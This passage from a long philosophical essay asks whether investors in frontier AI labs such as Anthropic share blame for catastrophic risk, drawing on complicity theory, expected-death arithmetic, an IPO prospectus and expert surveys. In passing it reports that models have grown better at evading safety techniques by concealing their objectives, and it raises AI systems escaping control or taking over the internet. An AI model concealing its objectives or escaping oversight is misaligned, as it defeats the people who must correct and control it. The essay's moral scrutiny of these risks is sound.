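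Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, calls it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons but cannot invest in the companies that make them credible. Fawzi Warsame, who leads his party's youth organisation, replied that "we can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity" (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The Graver committee had answered a similar charge of inconsistency in 2003, arguing that a country may buy weapons to defend itself and still refuse to own foreign arms makers for profit.

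Stoltenberg's argument works best as a defence of the weapons themselves. If they keep the peace and it is right to build them, there is no wrong for the fund to be complicit in. But if building them is wrong, Norway's reliance on them makes it complicit in a second way and does not excuse the fund's investment. The proposed exception also needs a defence based on probability, because a Trident missile would kill just as many people whichever country fired it. The committee would have to think that allied weapons are less likely than others to lead to a nuclear war, or more likely to prevent one.

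### Whether a risk can wrong anyone

Suppose a lab builds a dangerous model that never harms anyone. The lab's financiers can be complicit only if the lab has done something wrong, so we need to know whether merely putting people in danger wrongs them.

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, because people have an interest in not being in danger. A lottery ticket helps explain the appeal of this view. It is worth something before the draw, so a thief who takes it makes its owner worse off even if the number later loses. If Finkelstein is right, a lab that raises everyone's chance of dying early has already harmed everyone.

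But this harm is hard to find in the life of someone who escapes the danger. If a man in Peru never hears about the risky model and dies peacefully at 95, his life seems to have gone no worse because of it. Finkelstein could rightly say that the man's prospects were worse for a while, just as the ticket's owner was poorer until the draw. But it isn't clear that worse prospects matter to the man apart from what they might lead to.

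John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, holds that imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them. He compares it to laying traps on land that somebody might cross. Even if that person never goes there, the trapper has made a safe route unsafe and narrowed the person's choices without permission. This fits global risks well in that people can avoid a field but cannot move away from a worldwide catastrophe. But it fits less well when the danger is small and present everywhere, because no particular route is closed off. The man in Peru could marry, work and travel just as he would have anyway.

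Someone might reply to both philosophers that only actual harm matters. On this view, a reckless person may have a bad character but wrongs nobody if everyone escapes unhurt. The view is simple and avoids the conclusion that every motorist wrongs every pedestrian. Finkelstein and Oberdiek have to explain why careful driving is acceptable, perhaps by saying that nearly everyone benefits from a system that lets people drive.

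But suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in it at a sleeping stranger, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger doesn't wake. Most people would say that the man has wronged the stranger, who could justifiably be furious on finding out. A friend who lent him the revolver for this purpose would be complicit, even though nobody was hurt.

Oberdiek seems right that people can be wronged by a risk that never harms them, even if lost options don't fully explain why. If a lab wrongs people by endangering them, its financiers are complicit in that wrong as soon as it does so, even if no catastrophe follows.

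### If the catastrophe never comes

Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the contributor could expect when making it. By that standard, an investor who gave a lab money in 2026 should answer for the dangers that were foreseeable then, whatever the lab's models go on to do.

Their formula needs care when the wrong is a risk. Centrality is a share of the ways a wrong might happen, so an investor's centrality can be the same whether a disaster has one chance in ten or one in a million. The badness factor has to account for the likelihood instead. If the wrong is exposing people to danger, it is worse when the danger is greater.

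Judging people by what they could foresee conflicts with a common habit of blaming them for how things turn out. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked and runs over a child. We blame him far more than an equally careless driver who meets no child, although the difference between them was outside their control. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

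Financiers could be lucky in the same way. Suppose two investors each back a different lab, the labs are equally reckless, and only one causes a disaster. The investor in that lab has more to answer for, including deaths, and might owe the survivors compensation. But the other investor took the same gamble with other people's lives and seems no better a person. Collins and de Haan's distinction helps here because the unlucky investor may deserve blame for more things without deserving a greater degree of blame.

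So the absence of a catastrophe wouldn't show that the financiers were blameless. An investor who ignored good evidence of danger in 2026 would have acted recklessly even if that evidence later proved misleading. But fifty years of powerful AI without a disaster would be evidence that the risk had been smaller than critics feared, just as eighty years without a nuclear war may be evidence about deterrence. This evidence would be limited, because if a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back on it.

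### 80,000 expected deaths

The size of a risk can be surprising once it is multiplied by the number of people exposed. Suppose a funding round raises the chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The round then causes 8 million expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by the added chance that they occur. An investor who supplied 1% of the money would have a proportional share of 80,000:

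8,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 80,000

These figures are invented, and informed people disagree greatly about the real risk. If the round added one hundredth as much risk, the investor's share would still be 800 expected deaths.

There are other ways to divide the total than in proportion to the money, and Derek Parfit gave a well-known argument against proportional division. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing together on a platform. If you are one of the four, your proportional share is 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people by yourself somewhere else. You should save the ten, even though 25 is more than ten, because your decision should depend on the difference you make, and the miners would be saved without you.

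Applied to our investor, the different methods give very different answers:

| Method | Expected deaths assigned to the investor |
|---|---|
| Proportional share of the money | 80,000 |
| Difference made, if somebody else would certainly have replaced the investor | 0 |
| Difference made, if there was a 10% chance that the round would have collapsed without the investor | 800,000 |
| Full responsibility for every willing participant, as Zimmerman holds | 8,000,000 |

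The two middle rows assume that no rival lab would have created the same danger if the round had failed. The proportional method also leaves out the researchers, chip makers and customers without whom the money would have been useless. Assigning them part of the total would reduce the investor's share.

An investor deciding whether to join a round should care most about the difference its money would make. That difference may well be close to the proportional figure, since a lab that raises 1% less may build slightly less. But an investor who would certainly have been replaced has still helped pay for the danger. The 80,000 figure is best read as a rough measure of how large a part the investor plays in that danger, not as a count of killings.

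The calculation so far includes only the danger. Suppose the same round also has a 10% chance of speeding up medicine enough to save 100 million people. The round would then save 10 million lives in expectation and lose 8 million, for a net gain of 2 million. The investor's proportional share becomes a gain of 20,000 lives.

An investor has to judge these benefits by the same standard as the harms. If the round would have filled without its money, the investor made no difference to either the danger or the cures. It also has to compare the round with the alternatives, not only with doing nothing. Suppose a slower, more careful lab would save 9 million expected lives and cause 4 million expected deaths, a net gain of 5 million lives. Backing the faster lab is then hard to defend, even though its benefits exceed its risks.

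A favourable total may not satisfy the people in danger either. Someone dying of cancer might gladly accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a global disaster in return for a cure, while the parents of a healthy ten-year-old might refuse. The benefits may justify the risk overall, but the lab has still used its investors' money to risk other people's lives without their consent.

The investor's own profit is a much weaker justification. Norway has a better case than most investors because the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines* treat lasting returns for present and future generations as an ethical obligation. But those generations would be among the victims of a global catastrophe.

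### Weapons built to threaten

A government buys Trident missiles to deter its enemies, which works only if they believe it could kill millions of them. A lab sells models for everyday use, and a catastrophe would be a side effect that it hopes to avoid. An investor can want everything a lab sells without wanting the danger, but anyone who wants a nuclear deterrent must want it to threaten people. This makes the AI investor's purpose easier to defend, even though the missile maker's shareholders may hope just as sincerely that nobody ever fires one.

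Proximity to the harm, however, suggests that an AI lab's financiers are more complicit than a missile maker's. A missile kills nobody until a government launches it, deliberately or by mistake, and BAE's shareholders have no part in the launch. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might do terrible damage without any further human decision. The US and British governments, which buy the missiles, also answer to voters for the risks they take, at least in principle, whereas a lab may decide for itself how much danger is acceptable.

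Norway's weapons rule would therefore fit frontier AI labs poorly. The normal use of a chatbot violates no humanitarian principle, and a general-purpose model has more peaceful uses than a submarine. Under the suspended guidelines, critics of a lab would have had to rely on the clause on other serious violations of fundamental ethical norms. The Council on Ethics would then have had to judge how likely the lab was to cause a catastrophe, which it never had to do for Trident.

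## Warned share buyers and disagreement about AI risk

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first major frontier AI lab to list on a stock exchange, which gave anyone with a brokerage account reason to ask how likely such a lab was to cause a catastrophe. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The total was $93.5 billion when the sale closed the next day, because Anthropic had also given the banks running the sale an option to buy more shares.

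Anthropic had warned these buyers that some people think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Buyers accused of complicity could reply that nobody can blame them for siding with the optimists, because experts disagree about the danger.

### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It did not write that its models would endanger humanity. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, including its conditions. The danger would arise if developers built and ran such systems without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, and would be greatest in cases of misuse, replication, weaponisation or a high degree of autonomy. The Week's version replaces "or" with "and" and omits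 the conditions.

Other parts of the filing make the conditions less reassuring to a buyer. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and had sometimes failed. It also wrote that AI systems were already becoming more autonomous. Its models had got better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected its success to depend on building the best models, and warned that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

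American securities law requires a company's prospectus to tell share buyers how they might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everybody else. For example, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, which concerns who would pay. But a buyer who reads that warning also learns that such an incident could harm other people.

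Few people buying ten shares would have read the 93 pages of risk factors, but they could have learned of the dangers from the news. In September two former Anthropic safety researchers had said publicly that AI's danger to humanity was getting too little attention. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Both warnings were widely reported, including in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

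### The day before trading

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center accuses Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

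Anthropic responds that it has tried to start a "race to the top on safety", as a spokesperson put it in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). On the day trading began, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe.

The statement is weak evidence of how large the danger is. Its signatories could not agree on an estimate, because they include both safety researchers who fear extinction and accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible. They do agree that Anthropic is behaving badly, which is partly a moral judgement. Christopher Kutz signed it, as did the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. But they were condemning the company, not its shareholders, and Kutz has written that people do nothing wrong merely by buying stock.

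### Why the market was calm

In September, Peck asked analysts whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Naveen Sarma of the credit-rating company S&P answered "No", and said that whether a company might end civilisation does not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might help the labs, since companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about a security failure that cost shareholders money than about an apocalypse.

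These are a few people's impressions from two months before the flotation, not a survey of buyers. But there is good reason to expect investors to ignore the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone and an 80% chance that a lab's shares triple. Investors who care only about their savings should base their decision on the second possibility, because in the first they will have no use for money. A high share price is therefore not evidence that buyers have examined the danger and found it small.

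### How far the experts disagree

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee put the chance of extinction above 10%. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long dismissed such fears.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance, and all 24 more than 5%, if everyone took practical precautions.

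| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel (average) | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% |
| Delphi panel (average) | Catastrophe from competition to build AI | 2025 to 2030 | 16.6% |
| Forecasters in an earlier tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Dario Amodei | AI destroys humanity | None given | 10% to 25% |

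The panel and the forecasters were asked about different things, so the panel was not necessarily more pessimistic. The panel counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is only a little more than Anthropic raised in its flotation. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered. And the 21.5% is an average, so it does not show how much the experts' estimates differed.

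### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a buyer trusts two experts equally. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%. The obvious way to combine them is to add the two numbers and halve the result, which gives the arithmetic mean:

(0.1% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Another way is to multiply them and take the square root, which gives the geometric mean:

√(0.001 × 0.2) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%

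The arithmetic mean makes sense if the buyer thinks one expert is right but has no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, which by itself makes the overall risk about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are making rough guesses from the same evidence and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The higher estimate is 200 times the lower one, so the geometric mean, 1.4%, differs from each by a factor of about 14.

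The geometric mean gives a very confident optimist a lot of influence. If the first expert said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.14%. If any expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said.

A buyer could therefore reach a figure seven times lower just by choosing a different average. But even 1.4% is about one chance in 70, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. These figures are for the danger from AI as a whole, and one buyer adds very little to it. Still, these two experts disagree about how large the danger is, and it is large on either view.

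### Three buyers

Suppose Ruth, Colin and Ines each bought 100 shares in the flotation. Ruth spent weeks reading about AI risk and concluded that the chance of a catastrophe was about 0.1%. Colin read about Anthropic's revenue but never looked into the danger. Ines thought Amodei's estimate was about right and bought because she expected the shares to rise.

All three gave the lab the same amount of money, so their contributions are equal. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, any difference in blame must come mainly from what they knew or should have known.

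"Experts disagree" can mean that they disagree about how large the risk is, or about whether anyone may impose a risk of that size on people who have not accepted it. Two people could agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about whether a lab may take it. AI researchers have some expertise on the size of the risk, but knowing how neural networks work does not make someone an authority on whether a lab may impose it.

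### Ruth, who rejected the warning

Ruth disagrees with her critics about the facts. Philosophers have debated what to do when someone with the same evidence and equal skill at assessing it reaches a different conclusion. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers.

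Adam Elga agrees and argues that we should give such a person's view the same weight as our own. Otherwise Ruth could keep concluding that she was the better judge just because other people disagreed with her. Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better grounds for her answer, even though neither can tell which of them is right.

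On Elga's view, Ruth should raise her estimate a good deal if she considers the pessimists her equals. On Kelly's view, she may be able to stay close to 0.1%, but only if the evidence supports it. She can't believe whatever she likes on either view just because experts disagree. Their disagreement can also be a reason not to expose others to a possible danger, just as disagreement between two mycologists about whether a mushroom is poisonous is a reason not to serve it to guests.

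Ruth is also unlikely to know as much as the experts. Alvin Goldman suggests that a layperson choosing between experts should look at their track records and interests, and at whether other experts agree with them. It isn't clear whether Amodei's warnings serve his interests. A chief executive who says his own product is dangerous seems to be speaking against them, but Singh told Axios that a company promoting a flotation wants such talk. Ruth might therefore discount Amodei's estimate, but she would find it harder to dismiss the anonymous answers of 272 people.

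If Ruth investigated honestly, she deserves little blame even if she turns out to be wrong, because she did what we would want an investor to do. But she should not have treated her own figure as the only credible one. Before buying, she should have asked whether the purchase would still be justified if the risk were 1% or 5%.

### Colin, who never looked

Colin could say he didn't know the danger was serious. Gideon Rosen argues that someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. That requires an earlier failure, such as not reading something they ought to have read. But they may not have realised that they ought to read it, and then we have to ask whether they were to blame for that. Rosen thinks they are to blame only if this chain of failures goes back to something they did knowing it was wrong. Since we can rarely be sure that it does,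 he thinks we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

On Rosen's view, we can blame Colin if he saw a headline about extinction and scrolled past because he wanted to avoid finding a reason not to buy, but he seems innocent if it never occurred to him that the danger was his concern. This is hard to accept, because it would excuse people who care so little about others that they never wonder whether they are hurting anyone.

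Colin's ignorance is a poor excuse. In law and in everyday life, people usually judge ignorance by what a reasonable person would have found out. That depends on how easily the person could have checked, how bad the harm might be and whether they had any warning. Colin could have found Amodei's estimate in a minute, and the possible harm was as severe as harm can be. He can also do research when his own money is at stake, since he looked up Anthropic's revenue.

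Like Nagel's truck driver, Colin was careless not to check, whatever he would have found. He might reply that if he had looked, he could have agreed with Ruth. He may be right, but he could just as easily have agreed with Ines.

### Ines, who believed it

Ines cannot plead ignorance of the facts, since she accepts a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Her only possible defence from ignorance is that she sincerely thinks labs are entitled to take the risk. If she is wrong about that, Rosen would still excuse her, provided she was not to blame for her moral mistake. He says the same of an ancient slaveholder in a society where nobody questioned slavery.

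Elizabeth Harman disagrees. She accepts that ignorance of facts often excuses people, such as a host who poisons a guest with what he has good reason to think is sugar, but she denies that false moral beliefs do. In one of her examples, a Mafioso sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect his family's business. We blame him anyway, because he does not care enough about the people he kills. On Harman's view, Ines is to blame if she gives too little weight to people who never agreed to the risk, even if she has thought carefully about it.

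Harman seems right about the gangster. Her view is harder to apply to Ines, because thoughtful people disagree about when a technology's benefits justify its dangers, and someone can care deeply about others and still get the answer wrong. If Ines has thought hard about the people who might die and the patients better medicine might save, her mistake may not show a lack of concern. But she bought because she expected the price to rise, and a moral argument she thought of afterwards does little to excuse that.

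Moral uncertainty is also a reason for caution when caution requires little sacrifice. If Ines is unsure whether she may help to finance the lab, she can put her $8,300 into something else, such as shares in a railway company, and nobody could accuse her of wronging them. If she has a better reason for choosing Anthropic, such as making the lab safer or giving away what she earns, she needs to defend that reason directly.

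She might also point out that she is in as much danger as everybody else. This shows that she isn't a hypocrite, but it doesn't excuse her for endangering others, just as risking his own life doesn't excuse a drunk driver.

Ines deserves the most blame of the three, although she is the only one who took the warning seriously. Colin is still to blame, and Ruth is excused because she tried to find out, so this standard does not reward people for not finding out, though it may seem to. People who looked into the danger, took it seriously and did not buy do best by it.

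### Financing anything contested

A defender of the buyers could object that this standard would rule out financing anything controversial. Informed people have disagreed about genetically modified crops and nuclear power for decades. John Rawls argued that honest and careful people will keep disagreeing about many questions, because the evidence is complicated and their different experiences lead them to weigh it differently. If investors had to wait until the pessimists agreed, some very useful technologies might never be funded.

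This objection is right about most ventures. People who invest in something that a reasonable minority considers harmful are not reckless merely because the minority might be correct. But frontier AI differs from genetically modified crops because its worst outcome would be permanent and affect everyone. The people who give that outcome a 10% to 25% chance include the head of the company selling the shares, whereas seed companies do not warn their shareholders of any such risk from new crops.

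How much evidence we need before acting also depends on what happens if we are wrong. A quick glance is enough to decide that a gun is unloaded before putting it in a drawer, but not before pointing it at someone. Defenders of the labs can answer that delay also has high stakes, because people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. This is a serious objection, but cures that arrive ten years late still save everyone who falls ill afterwards, whereas extinction is permanent.

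A demand for caution needs some limit, since people can imagine almost anything leading to disaster. One crank's prediction should not stop an investment, but estimates from hundreds of informed people deserve more weight, even if they vary widely.

Investors also have a motive to believe the danger is small, because that belief lets them buy shares and profit with a clear conscience. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner suspects it needs expensive repairs, but he reminds himself that it has survived many storms, and eventually he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to that belief, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived. Tobacco companies later exploited a similar weakness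 in smokers by paying for research that helped them doubt that smoking was dangerous.

Even if no investor deceives themselves, the money will tend to come from people who underestimate the danger. If a hundred funds each estimate the danger honestly and a lab needs money from only ten, the ten that invest will mostly be those with the lowest estimates, and some of those estimates will be low by mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a more extreme version of this problem, in which a single optimist can decide for everyone.

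Ruth should therefore be suspicious of her 0.1% estimate, since she might not have bought the shares if she had reached a higher one. She could test it by asking what she would think of the same evidence if she had bet against Anthropic, or by showing her reasoning to someone who owns no shares and disagrees with her. If she were unwilling to do either, her weeks of reading would excuse her much less.

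## Investing in a dangerous lab to make it safer

Ines bought Anthropic shares because she expected the price to rise. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, had a better reason. He had worried for more than a decade that AI might wipe out humanity, and he hoped that investors like him would make the companies building it more careful. In December 2026, after his investment had made him very rich, he called for a halt to AI training.

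### What Tallinn hoped to do

Tallinn was sceptical about the danger until 2009, when he spent four hours talking to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about it. He later co-founded two organisations that work on such dangers, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. He also invested more than $100 million in over a hundred startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. One was DeepMind, whose board he sat on before Google bought it.

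He explained that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". In a later interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he added that investing gave him a voice in the companies, and that he was always a small investor because he tried not to speed them up. That claim is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's $124 million first round, although other investors later supplied much more.

Tallinn says he had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He was glad to see a lab founded with a focus on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another lab would add to the competition. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted to represent his worries, instead of taking one himself. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024.

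By April 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking labs to pause their most advanced work for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, but he was not sure anyone should be building such systems. Three years later he told Hsu that individual stakeholders had less and less say as Anthropic grew. He had played little part in its decision to delay releasing a powerful model called Mythos, and he did not think he could make any lab do something it didn't want to do.

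Tallinn, an Anthropic backer, told the BBC in December 2026 that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI does not stay under human control. He wants labs to stop training new models, though people could keep using the current ones (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion, according to *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026). This figure is rough. In April, Hsu presented him with an AI's guess of $10 billion, which he did not confirm. An $18 billion stake would be somewhat less than 2% of the company at its late-November valuation of a little over $1 trillion.

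### Displacing money that doesn't care

Gardner's arms dealer could justify his sales on the ground that they prevented worse ones, but only if that was why he made them. Most investors in AI labs fail this test. Tallinn's defence deserves more attention than theirs because, if we take him at his word, he passes.

"The lab would have got the money anyway" is a poor excuse for an ordinary investor, but Tallinn's plan to displace careless money works only if it is true. If other people would have supplied the whole $124 million, his investment gave Anthropic no extra money but did give it a shareholder who worried about extinction. If nobody else would have invested in his place, he displaced no one and helped to create a new competitor.

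Tallinn's investment may have displaced money from people who didn't care about the danger, since some of the other backers could have paid for the whole round. But some of those backers did care. The EA Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good, lists the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors. If backers like that would otherwise have taken Tallinn's share, he displaced money from people who were also concerned about the danger.

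Investors who lose their place in a funding round still have their money, and may put it into a rival lab with fewer scruples. Keeping careless investors out of one early round also did not keep them out of Anthropic, because the company soon needed far more than concerned individuals could provide and took billions from companies and funds with ordinary commercial motives.

The case for investing therefore depends mainly on the voice it bought.

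### When a complicit act is right overall

Lepora and Goodin hold that a complicit act can be a pro tanto wrong and still be right overall. In their example of a doctor who treats a torture victim, they weigh the relief of the victim's pain against the help the doctor gives the torturers. That help still counts against the treatment, even if the relief outweighs it.

Lepora and the bioethicist Joseph Millum had discussed the torture case earlier, and thought the doctor should consider the likely consequences, what the victim wants and how complicit the doctor would become. It is harder for an investor to appeal to what the victims want, because a patient can ask for treatment, but the people a lab endangers never asked Tallinn to buy a stake in it on their behalf.

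A good purpose is not enough to justify investing in a dangerous lab. Someone who joins a gang to reform it, with no prospect of succeeding, may deserve less blame than the other members, but he has not justified the help he gives them. An investor who hopes to make a lab safer needs good reason to expect influence and must have looked for a less harmful way to do the same good. Because the investor could be wrong about either the influence or the alternatives, they also have to keep checking the results.

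Some invented numbers show what the investor has to estimate. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of persuading the lab to take a precaution that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The expected benefit is a cut of 0.1 points:

0.1 × 1 = 0.1

If the investment also speeds up the lab, it makes the world safer on balance if this adds 0.02 points of risk, but more dangerous if it adds 0.3 points, however sincere the investor is. Even in the first case, the investor should have spent the money elsewhere if doing so would have reduced the risk by more.

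In 2021 Tallinn had some reason to expect influence over Anthropic. The company was tiny, he led the funding round, and its founders already shared many of his fears. But founders who are already worried need a worried investor less. A reckless lab would benefit more from such an investor, though it would be less likely to listen. Tallinn could also have foreseen that his influence would weaken, since a company that wants to build frontier models must raise billions from other people.

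**A less harmful route.** Tallinn could have given the money to researchers outside the labs or to campaigns for regulation, and he did fund such work as well. Safety research outside the labs has dangers too. He told Hsu that labs put almost every advance in safety straight into making their models more capable. For example, researchers who wanted to teach AI systems human preferences developed a way of training them on people's judgements, which later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Money given to campaigns for regulation, however, does not buy chips for any lab.

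Tallinn does well at checking the results. He admitted within two years that his plan had failed, which few investors do when a company's value is rising fast. After finding the current US administration unreceptive to regulation, he also turned to building public demand for it.

Aid workers faced a similar choice in the Rwandan refugee camps. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in late 1994 because it believed that aid was strengthening the people who had carried out the genocide. Other sections stayed into 1995, partly to press for changes. An aid group that leaves stops supplying the camps, but an investor who sells shares doesn't take any money out of the lab. Checking whether the investment has made the lab safer is therefore less useful unless the investor does it before the next payment.

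Tallinn's investment looks defensible if Anthropic would have started at about the same time without him, because he would then have added little to the danger, and even a small influence could outweigh that. If his support was essential, justifying the investment would take much more influence than he seems to have had.

### A $30 million seat at OpenAI

In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the foundation received no shares and could not profit. This makes the grant a better test than Tallinn's investment of whether a good purpose justifies funding a dangerous lab.

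Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from working closely with the lab and helping to shape its approach to safety and governance. It did not think OpenAI particularly needed the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Personal ties can give a funder a conflict of interest even if it owns no shares, and the foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and lived in the same house as Amodei.

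Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare for the dangers, but thought OpenAI was probably more interested in those dangers than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also stressed that the grant had bought a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

Other defenders argued that the grant was worthwhile if it sped up the whole race by only a tiny fraction of a percent while making OpenAI noticeably more careful. Nobody knows the size of either effect. A critic could answer that being somewhat more careful does little good at a company whose main business is making AI more capable. One defender also conceded that researchers worried about AI had sped up its development by working at OpenAI, perhaps by six months to three years. Most of those researchers did not join because of the grant, but if even a few did, their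 work may have mattered more than the $30 million.

For a while the results looked encouraging. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

The board also proved less powerful than it looked. Karnofsky had left in 2021, but the directors in November 2023 included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. That month the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

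OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, and once it depended on Microsoft and on employees with valuable stakes in the company, its directors could not use their legal powers freely. In 2017, a seat on a nonprofit's board had seemed about as much influence as a donor could hope for, and it was reasonable to think it might matter. A donor who hopes to restrain a lab should ask who will be funding it five years later.

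### Lending a lab a good name

Critics within the AI safety movement think the endorsement implied by an investment from backers like Tallinn was worth more to Anthropic than the money. Many talented people would have hesitated to join a company that might hasten a catastrophe, but it could reassure them that some of the people most worried about AI were funding it. On this view, much of Anthropic's early strength came from staff who trusted that endorsement.

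One person who declined an early invitation to invest in Anthropic suspected that the company was looking for endorsements. Investors in that position would have bought through a pooled fund whose manager held the voting rights, so they would have lent Anthropic their reputations without getting a vote.

Defenders of investing have suggested that an investor could try to avoid this by stating publicly that buying shares was not an endorsement. They add that one small investor's money makes no difference anyway. The critics reply that an investor who speaks out against a company can be left out of its next funding round, and that early money is harder to replace than later money.

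If the critics are right, Lepora and Goodin's contribution factor should be higher for Tallinn than for a stranger who invested the same amount, because the stranger's investment would not have persuaded anyone to join Anthropic. Tallinn's reputation made him likely to use his influence well, but it also made his support more valuable to the lab.

### A more careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's defenders reply that somebody was going to build these systems, and that one careful lab among the leaders is better than none. Such a lab can study dangers that appear only in the most capable models, show rivals that safety need not ruin a business, and give governments an example to copy when they write rules.

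The delay of Mythos gives this reply some support. Tallinn told Hsu that the delay was the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not restrain themselves. He hoped that once one company had held a model back, the others would feel less pressure to rush.

But a careful lab is also one more lab in the race. Tallinn says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, once hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to make AI safer. According to Tallinn, this became impossible once OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others were close behind. Tallinn backed DeepMind early on and later backed Anthropic. Anthropic was not the first to threaten DeepMind's lead, but it made the field more crowded and Hassabis's plan harder to carry out.

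Whether a careful lab is "better than none" depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have built similar models under leaders they trusted less. If they had gone into safety research elsewhere, there might have been one fewer competitor. The reply shows that backing Anthropic could have been reasonable, especially for someone who thought the race was unstoppable, but not that a well-intentioned lab makes the world safer merely by being at the frontier.

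### What owning shares does to a critic

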